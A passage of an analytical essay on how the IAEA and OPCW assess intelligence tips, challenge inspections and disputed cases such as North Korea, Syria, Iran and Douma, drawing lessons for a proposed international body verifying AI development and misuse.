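After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and governments told them where to look. In June 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence photographed a convoy of Iraqi trucks carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The photographs confirmed the intelligence. In July the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Iraq for breaking its agreement.

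That December, Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Board that the agency would have been a "paper tiger" if inspectors had relied on officials in Baghdad. He wanted to accept information from any source, including national intelligence services, and have two specialists in his own office examine it. He conceded that governments might have ulterior motives for supplying it, but thought ignoring it would be a worse mistake than trusting it too much. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020) describes how the plan divided the Board. Western governments supported it. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, objected that it would make spying legitimate and undermine respect for sovereignty.

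In February 1992 the Board reached a compromise. It reaffirmed that inspectors could seek additional information and visit additional places, and that they should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It did not act on Blix's request that all members share what they knew about violations, so sharing intelligence remained voluntary.

### From receipt to report

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) was the agency's first description to its members of how it handles outside information. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, on how intelligence arrives. A government usually gives papers or computer files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, but it may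 instead invite officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. A briefing protects the source better but may leave the inspectors with no document to examine.

Some third-party information is fairly routine. Each year the agency receives about 150 reports of suppliers refusing requests for nuclear equipment or material. It also receives around 700,000 entries in states' own accounts, so even a large intelligence file is a tiny share of what its staff read.

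The safeguards department keeps this material on a computer network separate from the rest of the agency's and logs all activity on it. It stores classified papers in safes inside secure offices. Staff may see a file only if their work requires it. All agency employees sign a confidentiality pledge that still binds them after they leave.

Specialists then judge whether the information is credible. The agency gives the example of a published article on nuclear research, for which they would consider the journal's reputation, look for technical errors and ask whether the work involved anything the state should have declared. A secret document is harder to assess because it may have no known author. Rauf and Kelley complain that the agency has no transparent procedure for confirming that intelligence is authentic.

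If the information passes this stage, it goes to a state evaluation group. The agency has one for every country with a safeguards agreement. The group compares the information with the country's declarations, inspectors' measurements, trade data, scientific papers and satellite pictures. A picture might show a building missing from the site map the country supplied. In 2014, the agency bought satellite pictures from about 20 companies.

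Inspectors' swipe samples go to a laboratory, where analysts use computer models to compare the particles with the work the state says it does at the site. Before treating a mismatch as suspicious, they check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere.

Checking a claim of contamination can take years. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran. Iran said the particles had come in on imported second-hand equipment. Pakistan, where the equipment came from, later gave the agency centrifuge parts for comparison. In 2005 the agency reported that the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

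When questions remain, the IAEA always raises them first with the state concerned. It may write a letter or ask to visit a site. The IAEA says its staff can then complete the assessment and resolve the concern in most cases. Some tips have turned out to be accurate and others not credible, but the agency has not published how many of each.

Several layers of managers and an internal committee review each group's conclusions before the Director General reports to the Board. The report is usually annual, but the agency also informs the Board of credible signs of weapons work. Inspectors will report that they found no sign of a secret programme only if the country has also accepted an additional protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model that gives them wider access. Even then, they cannot prove that no secret programme exists.

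Rauf and Kelley also argue that inspectors must not become a "feedback loop" through which intelligence agencies learn which of their sources are accurate. The rule is sensible for confidential exchanges, but an agency that supplied intelligence about a suspected site can learn much the same from any published finding about that site.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea sent the IAEA a report on its nuclear material. Inspectors took samples at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said that the plutonium there, and the liquid waste from separating it, had come from a single operation in 1990.

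Some of the plutonium in such a sample slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to more than one round of purification. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

The United States then gave the agency satellite pictures of two structures that North Korea had not listed. They looked like nuclear waste stores, disguised with planted trees and other camouflage. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated.

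At talks in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix asked to visit both sites. He relied on an earlier invitation to see any site, declared or not. According to the IAEA, he did not yet invoke the agency's right to a special inspection, which lets inspectors go beyond the usual places. The North Koreans replied that it would not be "normal" to take samples on a visit by invitation. On 9 February 1993 Blix made a formal request under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA reported. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military.

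Later that month the agency's staff showed the American pictures to the Board in a closed session. According to Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the Board called access "essential and urgent". In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. Inspectors never got their samples from the two sites.

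The pictures helped the inspectors decide where to go next, but their suspicion came from samples of North Korea's plutonium that they had taken themselves. North Korea could dismiss the pictures as American propaganda more easily than it could dismiss the samples.

### The Niger documents, 2003

In early 2003 the American government was arguing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. One of its claims was that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in February American officials handed over copies of letters that appeared to record a sale of uranium by Niger.

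The agency's staff compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and with publicly available facts. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Others had the wrong letterhead or referred to the wrong constitution. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

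Mayhew cites this episode as evidence that the agency can be trusted to check what powerful members give it. The episode is good evidence of the agency's independence, since ElBaradei contradicted its largest funder just before a war, but weaker evidence that the agency would catch a skilled forger, because these forgeries were crude.

### How much a tip should change an inspector's mind

An honest tip can still be wrong. Suppose, in an invented example, that inspectors are considering 1,000 suspected violations, of which 50 are real, and that an intelligence service sends a tip in 60% of the real cases and 6% of the innocent ones.

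The service would then send 30 tips about real violations and 57 about innocent activity. Only about 34% of the 87 tips would be right, even though the service is ten times as likely to send one when there is a real violation as when there is not.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the tip, the odds of a violation are 1 to 19. The tip multiplies them by 10, because 60% is ten times 6%, so they become 10 to 19. A second tip with the same rates multiplies them by 10 again, giving 100 to 19, or a probability of about 84%.

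The second multiplication is valid only if the tips are independent, meaning that whatever made the first wrong would not also make the second wrong. If another service passes on the same informant's story, the probability stays at 34%. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It seems to have happened with Niger. The CIA had received reports of the uranium sale from a foreign service before the letters reached American officials, and those reports appear to have been based on the same forgeries.

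An inspectorate could ask each supplier whether its source had also spoken to other services. The supplier might be able to answer without naming the source, but it might not know.

The next table also shows what a physical test can add if swipe samples indicate undeclared uranium in 80% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones.

| Evidence | Chance of a real violation |
|---|---|
| No tip | 5% |
| One tip | 34% |
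| One tip from a service that sends tips in 20% of innocent cases | 14% |
| The same informant's story from two services | 34% |
| Two independent tips | 84% |
| One tip, then samples with undeclared uranium | 98% |
| One tip, then samples without it | 10% |

The samples are useful because they can clear a suspect as well as incriminate one. A second tip will usually just add to the suspicion, because governments rarely give inspectors intelligence that clears a rival.

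### Syria, 2007–11

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials gave the IAEA photographs taken inside it and said that it had been an almost finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. ElBaradei complained that the Americans had waited until after the bombing to share the evidence. By the time they did, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building.

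Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and took samples. The samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium of a kind Syria had not declared. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. The agency also compared the American photographs with commercial satellite pictures, and studied the building's water supply and Syria's purchases abroad. Syria would not let inspectors return to the site.

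In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. In June the Board voted to find Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The case was strong because the uranium particles and the photographs supported each other. The particles alone did not prove that there had been a reactor, and critics could dismiss the photographs as American intelligence.

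Yousry Abushady, a former head of section in the safeguards department, called the accusation false in a comment on the article by Jenkins. But physical evidence remained long after the building was gone. In 2024 inspectors sampled three other Syrian sites that might have been linked to it and found many particles of processed uranium at one of them, the agency reported in 2025.

### Iran, from the 2005 documents to the stolen archive

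In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a set of documents that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described research on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile, possibly to carry a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries.

Much of this work might have taken place only on paper or on computers, where it would have left no uranium particles. Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006, gives several reasons to doubt the documents. According to the journalist Gareth Porter, a former German official said that they came from a member of an exile group hostile to the Iranian government. Iran never saw the full set, which contained errors that nobody had satisfactorily explained. Jenkins concedes that there is no proof the documents were fabricated.

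The agency's staff looked for other evidence that supported or contradicted the documents. By November 2011 they had information from more than ten governments, as well as satellite pictures, purchasing records, interviews and some of Iran's own answers. They judged it credible overall, and the European Union then imposed harsh sanctions. Outsiders could not tell how many independent sources the governments' information came from.

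A year later, the Associated Press obtained a leaked graph of calculations about the force of a nuclear explosion. It said the officials who leaked the graph wanted to strengthen the case against Iran. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine. The leak made the graph public while the IAEA would not even confirm that it knew of it.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and had done some further work later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and the acquisition of some technical skills. The agency found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter ten years after the American briefing.

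The Iran case did not stay closed for long. On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of files from a secret Iranian nuclear archive. Israel shared them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the IAEA had still not questioned Iran or demanded to visit a site. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, replied that his staff took no information at face value and sent inspectors only where they were needed.

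In early 2019 inspectors visited a warehouse in Tehran that Netanyahu had named in his speech, and took samples that contained processed uranium Iran had not declared. The following year the agency asked to visit two more sites. Iran answered that "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not entitle the agency to make such requests. On 19 June 2020 the Board voted to call on Iran to give access. Maslov and Ustinov note that this was the Board's first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years, and that Russia and China opposed it. Iran let the inspectors in that August and September, and they found uranium particles at both sites.

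The samples show that Iran had undeclared nuclear material to explain, whatever Israel's reasons for publicising the files, but they do not show that every page in the archive is genuine. Iran's accusations of 2025 and 2026 went further and concerned the agency's own conduct.

### The dispute over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Since Iraq, the agency had gradually moved from judging each nuclear plant separately to assessing a country's nuclear activities as a whole, which it called the State-level concept. Inspectors had previously done much the same things at every plant of a given type. Now they could make fewer visits in countries whose programmes they understood well and concentrate on the most likely routes to a bomb. This gave the agency's staff more discretion and made the information behind their choices more important.

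Russian diplomats had adapted their label "intelligence-driven" from "information-driven", a phrase the agency itself used until 2011. The argument grew even after the agency dropped the phrase. At a Board meeting in June 2012, several countries questioned the whole concept. Mayhew thinks the decision on Syria a year earlier had made some of them notice how much the agency used intelligence. That September, Russia accused the agency's staff of deciding how to inspect countries "behind closed doors".

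Iran's ambassador argued that Western countries were using his country's case to give inspectors unrestricted access to the national security affairs of developing nations. Others worried that staff might use the vague factor of "cooperation", one of six the agency considered when planning inspections, to reward or punish governments. Rockwood, the agency's senior safeguards lawyer until 2013, found Russia's role surprising. As a recognised nuclear power, Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it had supported the earlier reforms.

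Amano's first reply, an 11-page paper in August 2013, made matters worse. Critics attacked the paper and the concept, and senior officials contradicted one another about what the terms meant. After six technical meetings with members, the agency produced the much longer paper of 2014. In it, the agency explained that cooperation meant measurable things, such as sending reports on time and giving inspectors visas. It also described the checks on outside information and promised that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of the system.

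That September the General Conference of all members recorded that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the agency. This settled the worry that inspectors would use it to demand access a country had never granted. Some of the more vocal critics received the 2014 paper well, according to Mayhew, but other members still wanted further assurances. The Board took note of the paper without approving or disapproving it.

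Members did not settle who may examine the intelligence behind an accusation. Russia proposed that the agency's staff describe their information to the Board and defend it in open discussion, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015). The rule would have applied when staff concluded that a country without an additional protocol had undeclared activities and had not cooperated. The United States objected that this went beyond anything the Board had discussed. In October Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, also asked the agency to disclose the origin of any information its own inspectors had not gathered.

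Russia had identified a weakness, because some governors have to rely on the staff's word that the evidence is sound when they vote on whether a country has broken its obligations. But if the agency had to name its sources to 35 governments, including some friendly to the accused country, few intelligence services would give it anything sensitive.

Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, exaggerate when they argue that third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. They count six findings: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Their description fits Syria much better than it fits Romania, Libya or North Korea. In Romania a new government reported what the old one had done, Libya admitted its own programme, and in North Korea the inspectors' samples came before the American pictures.

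When the agency's staff use a tip to find evidence of their own, they can defend that evidence openly and keep the tip secret. This worked well at the Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020, but badly for the 2005 documents, because inspectors had much less to measure.

### What an AI body would lack

An AI body could copy much of this routine. It could restrict access to secret files, have specialists check them for mistakes, and question the accused government before reporting to its members. But it would have more trouble finding anything to test the files against.

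The inspectors in North Korea noticed a problem because they had a declaration to compare with their samples. Under an AI agreement, governments might declare their data centres and large training runs, but criminals would not declare their plans to misuse a model. Mayhew points out that a nuclear allegation is usable only if it names a place that inspectors can reach. A tip about AI misuse may name only an email address or an account, perhaps on a server in a country unconnected to the attack.

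The greatest loss for an AI inspectorate would be having no equivalent of the uranium particle. A government that wants to hide uranium has to clean every surface, and can seldom be sure it has succeeded. The mix of isotopes in a particle also helps inspectors work out what was done with the material. The IAEA can send parts of the same sample to laboratories in different countries, so that no single government controls the result.

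A record of someone's conversation with an AI model has none of these advantages. Its owner can delete it, possibly without leaving a trace. An intelligence service could also fabricate one, and an inspector who received only a copy might not be able to tell it from a real one. Running the same model on the same requests would show whether it could have given the recorded answers, but not whether anyone had actually made those requests.

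AI companies could make changes to their records detectable. Each day a company could compute a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, and deposit it with the international body. Inspectors could later check that the logs still matched the code. A match would show that the company had not edited the logs since that day, though they might have been incomplete or false from the start. The method would not help with models that users download and run themselves.

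Records held by different organisations would be more convincing. If a company's logs, a bank's payment records and the malicious code on a victim's computer all pointed to the same person, anyone framing that person would have had to tamper with all three. The body would need cooperation from each organisation, probably in several countries, and might not get it before the attack was over.

Forgery is also becoming easier. The forger of the Niger letters used the name of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. A forger with an AI model could now catch that mistake in seconds. Inspectors can use the same models to look for errors, but a careful forger will have removed the obvious ones.

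A weaker test would change the result in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search of a company's logs supports a tip in 50% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. The second figure is above zero because innocent requests can look suspicious. After one tip, a search that found something would raise the probability of misuse from 34% to about 72%, compared with 98% for the uranium samples. A search that found nothing would lower it only to about 23%. At 72%, a company would have good reason to suspend an account while it investigated, but a body that publicly accused a government on such evidence would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

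## How a suspicion becomes an inspection: the chemical weapons record

Inspectors who believe a tip still need access to the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member government can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including an undeclared military base. The accused government has no right to refuse, but no government has demanded a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997.

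### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the rules in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and, in more detail, in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* of its verification annex.

The accusing government sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The request must give the country, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the government thinks the country has broken, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The treaty does not define "appropriate", so a government could probably offer sanitised intelligence. It can also withhold the exact location at first, because the Director-General need not tell the accused government the location until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

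The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. At least 31 of the 41 members must vote to stop it. Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls this a "red light" rule and notes that members who abstain or stay away in effect help the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it.

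The inspectors then go to the country, where the host has to meet a series of deadlines.

| Latest time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or offers a wider one |
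| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host lets the inspectors inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has five days' warning. Asada cites experts who think this is tolerable, because modern equipment can find traces of a chemical agent in a production vessel even after thorough cleaning. Asada trusts the traffic records less, since they are worthless if a cheating host keeps them. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can check vehicles themselves, but not people leaving on foot or in private cars.

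Once inside, inspectors negotiate with the host over access to each building and room. Under the rules of managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also make inspectors choose a few buildings at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. A host may also limit access if its constitution protects private property from searches. It may not use this exception to hide a violation, but Asada doubts that this ban would be effective.

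None of the inspectors may come from the accusing or the accused country. They finish a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one about a month after the inspection. They report the facts and how far the host cooperated. Every member receives the final report, but the OPCW keeps the details of the original accusation in its own files, which gives an intelligence service some protection.

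The Council reviews the report and considers whether the accuser abused the procedure. If so, it can make the accuser pay some of the cost of the inspection. The bill would hardly deter a rich country, though the embarrassment of being found to have abused the procedure might.

### Why no government has asked

Robert Mathews, a scientific adviser to the Australian delegation, writes in the same book as Asada that when diplomats were finishing the treaty in 1992, some people expected at least three or four inspection requests a year. He notes that several governments instead settled their doubts by asking another member for an explanation, which it must give within ten days.

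In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons and named Sudan as another concern, but it did not request an inspection of either country. Asada suggests four reasons. The inspectors might find nothing, and the public might take that as proof of innocence. Iran might demand an inspection in return, which would be awkward because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse inspections that threaten national security, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow. A request might also reveal intelligence sources or damage relations with the accused country.

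These reasons can combine, as they did in April 2018. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites, including 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that governments able to aim missiles so precisely could have given the OPCW a map of the site. Greengarden also counts at least twelve Council members that would probably have supported a request, one more than the accuser needed.

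But OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah. The Council had ordered two inspections a year there, and after the visit of November 2017 the OPCW reported no listed chemicals in the samples and no forbidden activity. Syria had delayed the first visit until more than five weeks after the notice, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have been faster and might have been more thorough. It might also have produced another clean result, particularly if Syria was storing chlorine, which has many lawful uses. That would have made it much harder for the three governments to justify the missiles.

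Greengarden also considers the risk that Syria would have refused an inspection, as North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993. An open refusal would have been useful evidence, but it would also have shown that the treaty's strongest tool could fail the first time anyone used it.

Governments also disagree about when it is proper to request a challenge inspection. Developing countries have argued that the accuser must first try to resolve the matter by asking for an explanation. European governments reply that negotiators deliberately changed the treaty's wording from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible", and Asada thinks they have the better legal argument. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become fairly routine, while India objected that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity".

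The lack of requests probably now deters governments from making one, because the first in nearly thirty years would look extraordinarily hostile. Asada proposes that a government start by requesting an inspection of a friendly country over a technical question. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, also urged members to set a precedent. Members have instead kept to asking for explanations, which is less confrontational. In March 2026, Ukraine supported a request by several governments for Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison (Ukraine, 2026). When Russia received a similar request in 2021 about an earlier poisoning of Navalny, it replied with questions of its own.

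### What the OPCW did in Syria instead

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. After reports of chlorine attacks, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 with Syria's agreement. Greengarden thinks this was a way to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation of itself. The mission's staff had deployed to Syria 112 times by the end of 2022, according to SIPRI's *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2022*. They could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not identify who had used it.

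In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia, Syria's ally, criticized the investigators' methods and vetoed proposals to extend their mandate, which ended in November 2017.

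Russia has no veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the OPCW formed the Investigation and Identification Team. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo that calls for a tougher line on Russia, credits the two-thirds voting rule with letting the OPCW act where a single country can block other bodies. Russia had delayed decisions but had not stopped the organisation's work.

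Al-Bab (2020) reported that the team found "reasonable grounds" to blame the Syrian government for a series of attacks in March 2017. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Syria refused to recognise the team or cooperate with it, so the investigators had to work largely from outside the country.

### Testing what governments supplied

OPCW inspectors prefer samples they have collected themselves and can account for at every moment until a laboratory opens them. They could not safely visit Khan Shaykhun, so they relied on samples other people had brought out, tests of victims, and interviews.

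The joint mechanism then tested the accusation against Syria using samples of a sarin ingredient that the OPCW still had from the stockpile Syria gave up in 2014. Chemists compared impurities in that ingredient with those in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. The investigators used the impurities roughly as nuclear inspectors use uranium particles, and concluded that the sarin had very probably been made from Syria's stock. French intelligence had also blamed Syria, partly because of the sarin's composition, but the investigators could base their finding on laboratory work they had commissioned.

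The accusations against Russia over Ukraine are harder to judge because the evidence is uneven. The OPCW based its finding of the tear gas CS on the battlefield on grenades and on soil and plant samples from the front, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. When the Czech Republic (2026) raised both subjects at the OPCW, its evidence for riot-control agents such as CS was samples whose chain of custody the OPCW had verified, but for chloropicrin it cited a joint Dutch and German statement. The chloropicrin accusation may well be true, but so far other governments have to rely largely on the word of the states making it.

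### The Douma dispute

The fact-finding mission's staff reached Douma about two weeks after the attack of 7 April 2018, which killed around 43 people. They found two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged the scene.

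Two OPCW inspectors also objected, and their objections leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had examined the cylinders in Douma. In a draft assessment, he judged it more likely that people had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. If he was right, the obvious suspects were the rebels who held the town. The second inspector complained in an internal email that managers' edits had made an early report misleading. He said the edited report overstated the evidence for chlorine gas, because the samples contained only low levels of chlorine compounds. He also said it left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

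The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, stood by the report and said that the two men had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson was not a member of the mission and had only assisted it. The second man had never left the command post in Damascus, and he left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

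This reply addressed the critics' standing more than their arguments. Whatever his position, Henderson had seen the cylinders, and the complaint about editing concerned a draft from when the second inspector was still involved.

The Investigation and Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023. Its investigators brought in outside specialists, modelled the fall of the cylinders and the spread of the gas, and considered whether someone could have staged the attack. They found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected this finding too. The evidence for an air attack is now considerably stronger than the evidence for staging, but the OPCW took almost five years to set it out, and the investigators worked for the organisation the critics had accused. An AI body would do well to publish its inspectors'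 serious dissenting views, with its reasons for rejecting them, before someone else publishes them.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government admitted OPCW experts, who had made four visits by September 2025, according to Jusoor's *Russia Sabotages Chemical Weapons Inspections in Syria* (2025). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026 inspectors found extensive documents, as well as chemical munitions that Assad's government had never declared, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By September 2026 the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

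Years earlier, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had declared and of 25 of its 27 declared production facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage*. The inspectors had correctly checked what Syria declared, but the declaration was incomplete. They had long suspected this and kept questioning Syria, but they could not find the missing weapons until Syria had a new government that wanted them found.

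The discovery confirms that Assad's government hid weapons, but it does not establish who carried out any particular attack. The cylinders at Douma contained chlorine, which a government can buy without keeping a secret stockpile.

### The trigger in the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule.

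| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request an inspection | Any member | Any member; the Council can also propose one |
| Council's decision | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | The inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
| Suspect's vote | None | Article X does not take it away |
| Deadline for entry | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
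| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General, excluding nationals of both states | Both states must approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory |

The Council would begin with only the United States and China as members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites with one vote. The two could agree to inspect a building in Brazil, but the rule would fail for the inspections each cares about most, which are those of the other's sites.

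The 24-hour deadline also starts only when the Council has agreed, and Scher and colleagues set no time limit for its decision in Article X. A suspect on the Council would hear the accusation when the discussion began, and could start moving chips while its diplomats asked for more information. The Convention, by contrast, lets an accuser keep the location secret until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

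If a Council of two barred the suspect from voting, the accuser would decide alone, and either power could send inspectors into the other's most sensitive buildings whenever it liked. A larger Council would make such a bar workable, and it could have elected members, as the OPCW's Council does. In the election for 2026 to 2028, Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Council, while Ukraine won one, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. But the United States and China would be unlikely to join a treaty that let other countries vote them off the Council.

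A quota of inspections that need no vote might suit the two powers better. The New START nuclear treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each without anyone else's approval, though inspectors could visit only agreed sites. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 20 inspections, which would stop either side from harassing the other. If each power could use even five of those without the Council's consent, a government hiding a data centre would risk an inspection.

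One argument for the consensus rule is that neither power is likely to accept a treaty that lets foreigners into any building it owns. The American law of 1998 also suggests that the president might refuse an inspection even if the treaty required it. A veto would at least make the right to refuse explicit. The accuser would also learn a little from a refusal. To use invented figures, if guilty governments always refused and innocent ones refused half the time to protect military secrets, a refusal would only double the odds of guilt.

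The greater danger is that the refusal could lead to an attack. The draft allows members to sabotage or bomb a forbidden project as a last resort, and a blocked inspection removes one of the few peaceful ways to find out whether the project exists.

### What an inspector could do about misuse

Most of the data centre inspections that researchers have proposed focus on hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitoring the gates and pointing cameras at the chips. Belfield would have inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering, which would help protect trade secrets.

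These checks could expose a forbidden training run or stolen chips, but would reveal almost nothing about misuse. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with finished models. They note that many companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but that nobody outside the companies knows how thorough these searches are.

Inspectors could help answer that question at the company's offices. With the company's agreement, they could open test accounts that its monitoring staff did not know about, send requests resembling those of a known attacker, and see how long the staff took to notice. They could also review a random selection of past cases and ask why employees had closed some accounts and left others open. Inspectors could do all of this on an ordinary scheduled visit, without a tip about a particular criminal.

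Managed access would need different rules at an AI company. Logging off the computers is a reasonable precaution at a chemical plant, but here it would remove most of the evidence. Company staff could instead search for a named account while an inspector watched, and show only the matching records. The inspector would see that the search took place without reading other customers' conversations. Chemical inspectors' exit checks would not help much either, because an employee could carry the important files out in a pocket or delete them from home.

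When a tip names an account, a request for logs will usually work better than a visit. Speed matters most, so the first step should be to ask the company to preserve the records without yet handing them over. Under the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one member country can already ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. An international AI body could pass such requests to countries outside the convention, including China. A court or regulator in the company's own country could then decide what to release.

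A company that receives a preservation request learns which account interests the investigators, and an employee might warn the user. The body could reduce this risk by including the account in a longer list, but this would somewhat reduce the privacy of the other people listed.

A visit makes more sense when investigators suspect the company itself, for example because its records have gaps or its managers have ignored repeated warnings. It is also better when suspects run a downloaded model on their own servers, because they are unlikely to answer a request for logs. If the suspects are criminals, the local police can search the building with a warrant and copy the disks, and an international inspector would be useful mainly as a technical adviser. If they work for the government, the police will not search the building, so the body would need a right of entry that the government could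 not veto.

Many suspects will have rented a server instead. The rental company can copy the disk in minutes if someone asks before the customer deletes the data. An inspector who arrives the next day may find the server already rented to another customer.

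## When inspectors are used, or suspected, as spies

Inspectors inside a guarded building see things that foreign intelligence services want to know about. Governments may therefore try to place spies among the inspectors, and the host may suspect this even when no one has done it. The best-documented case is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s.

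### An inspectorate that needed intelligence

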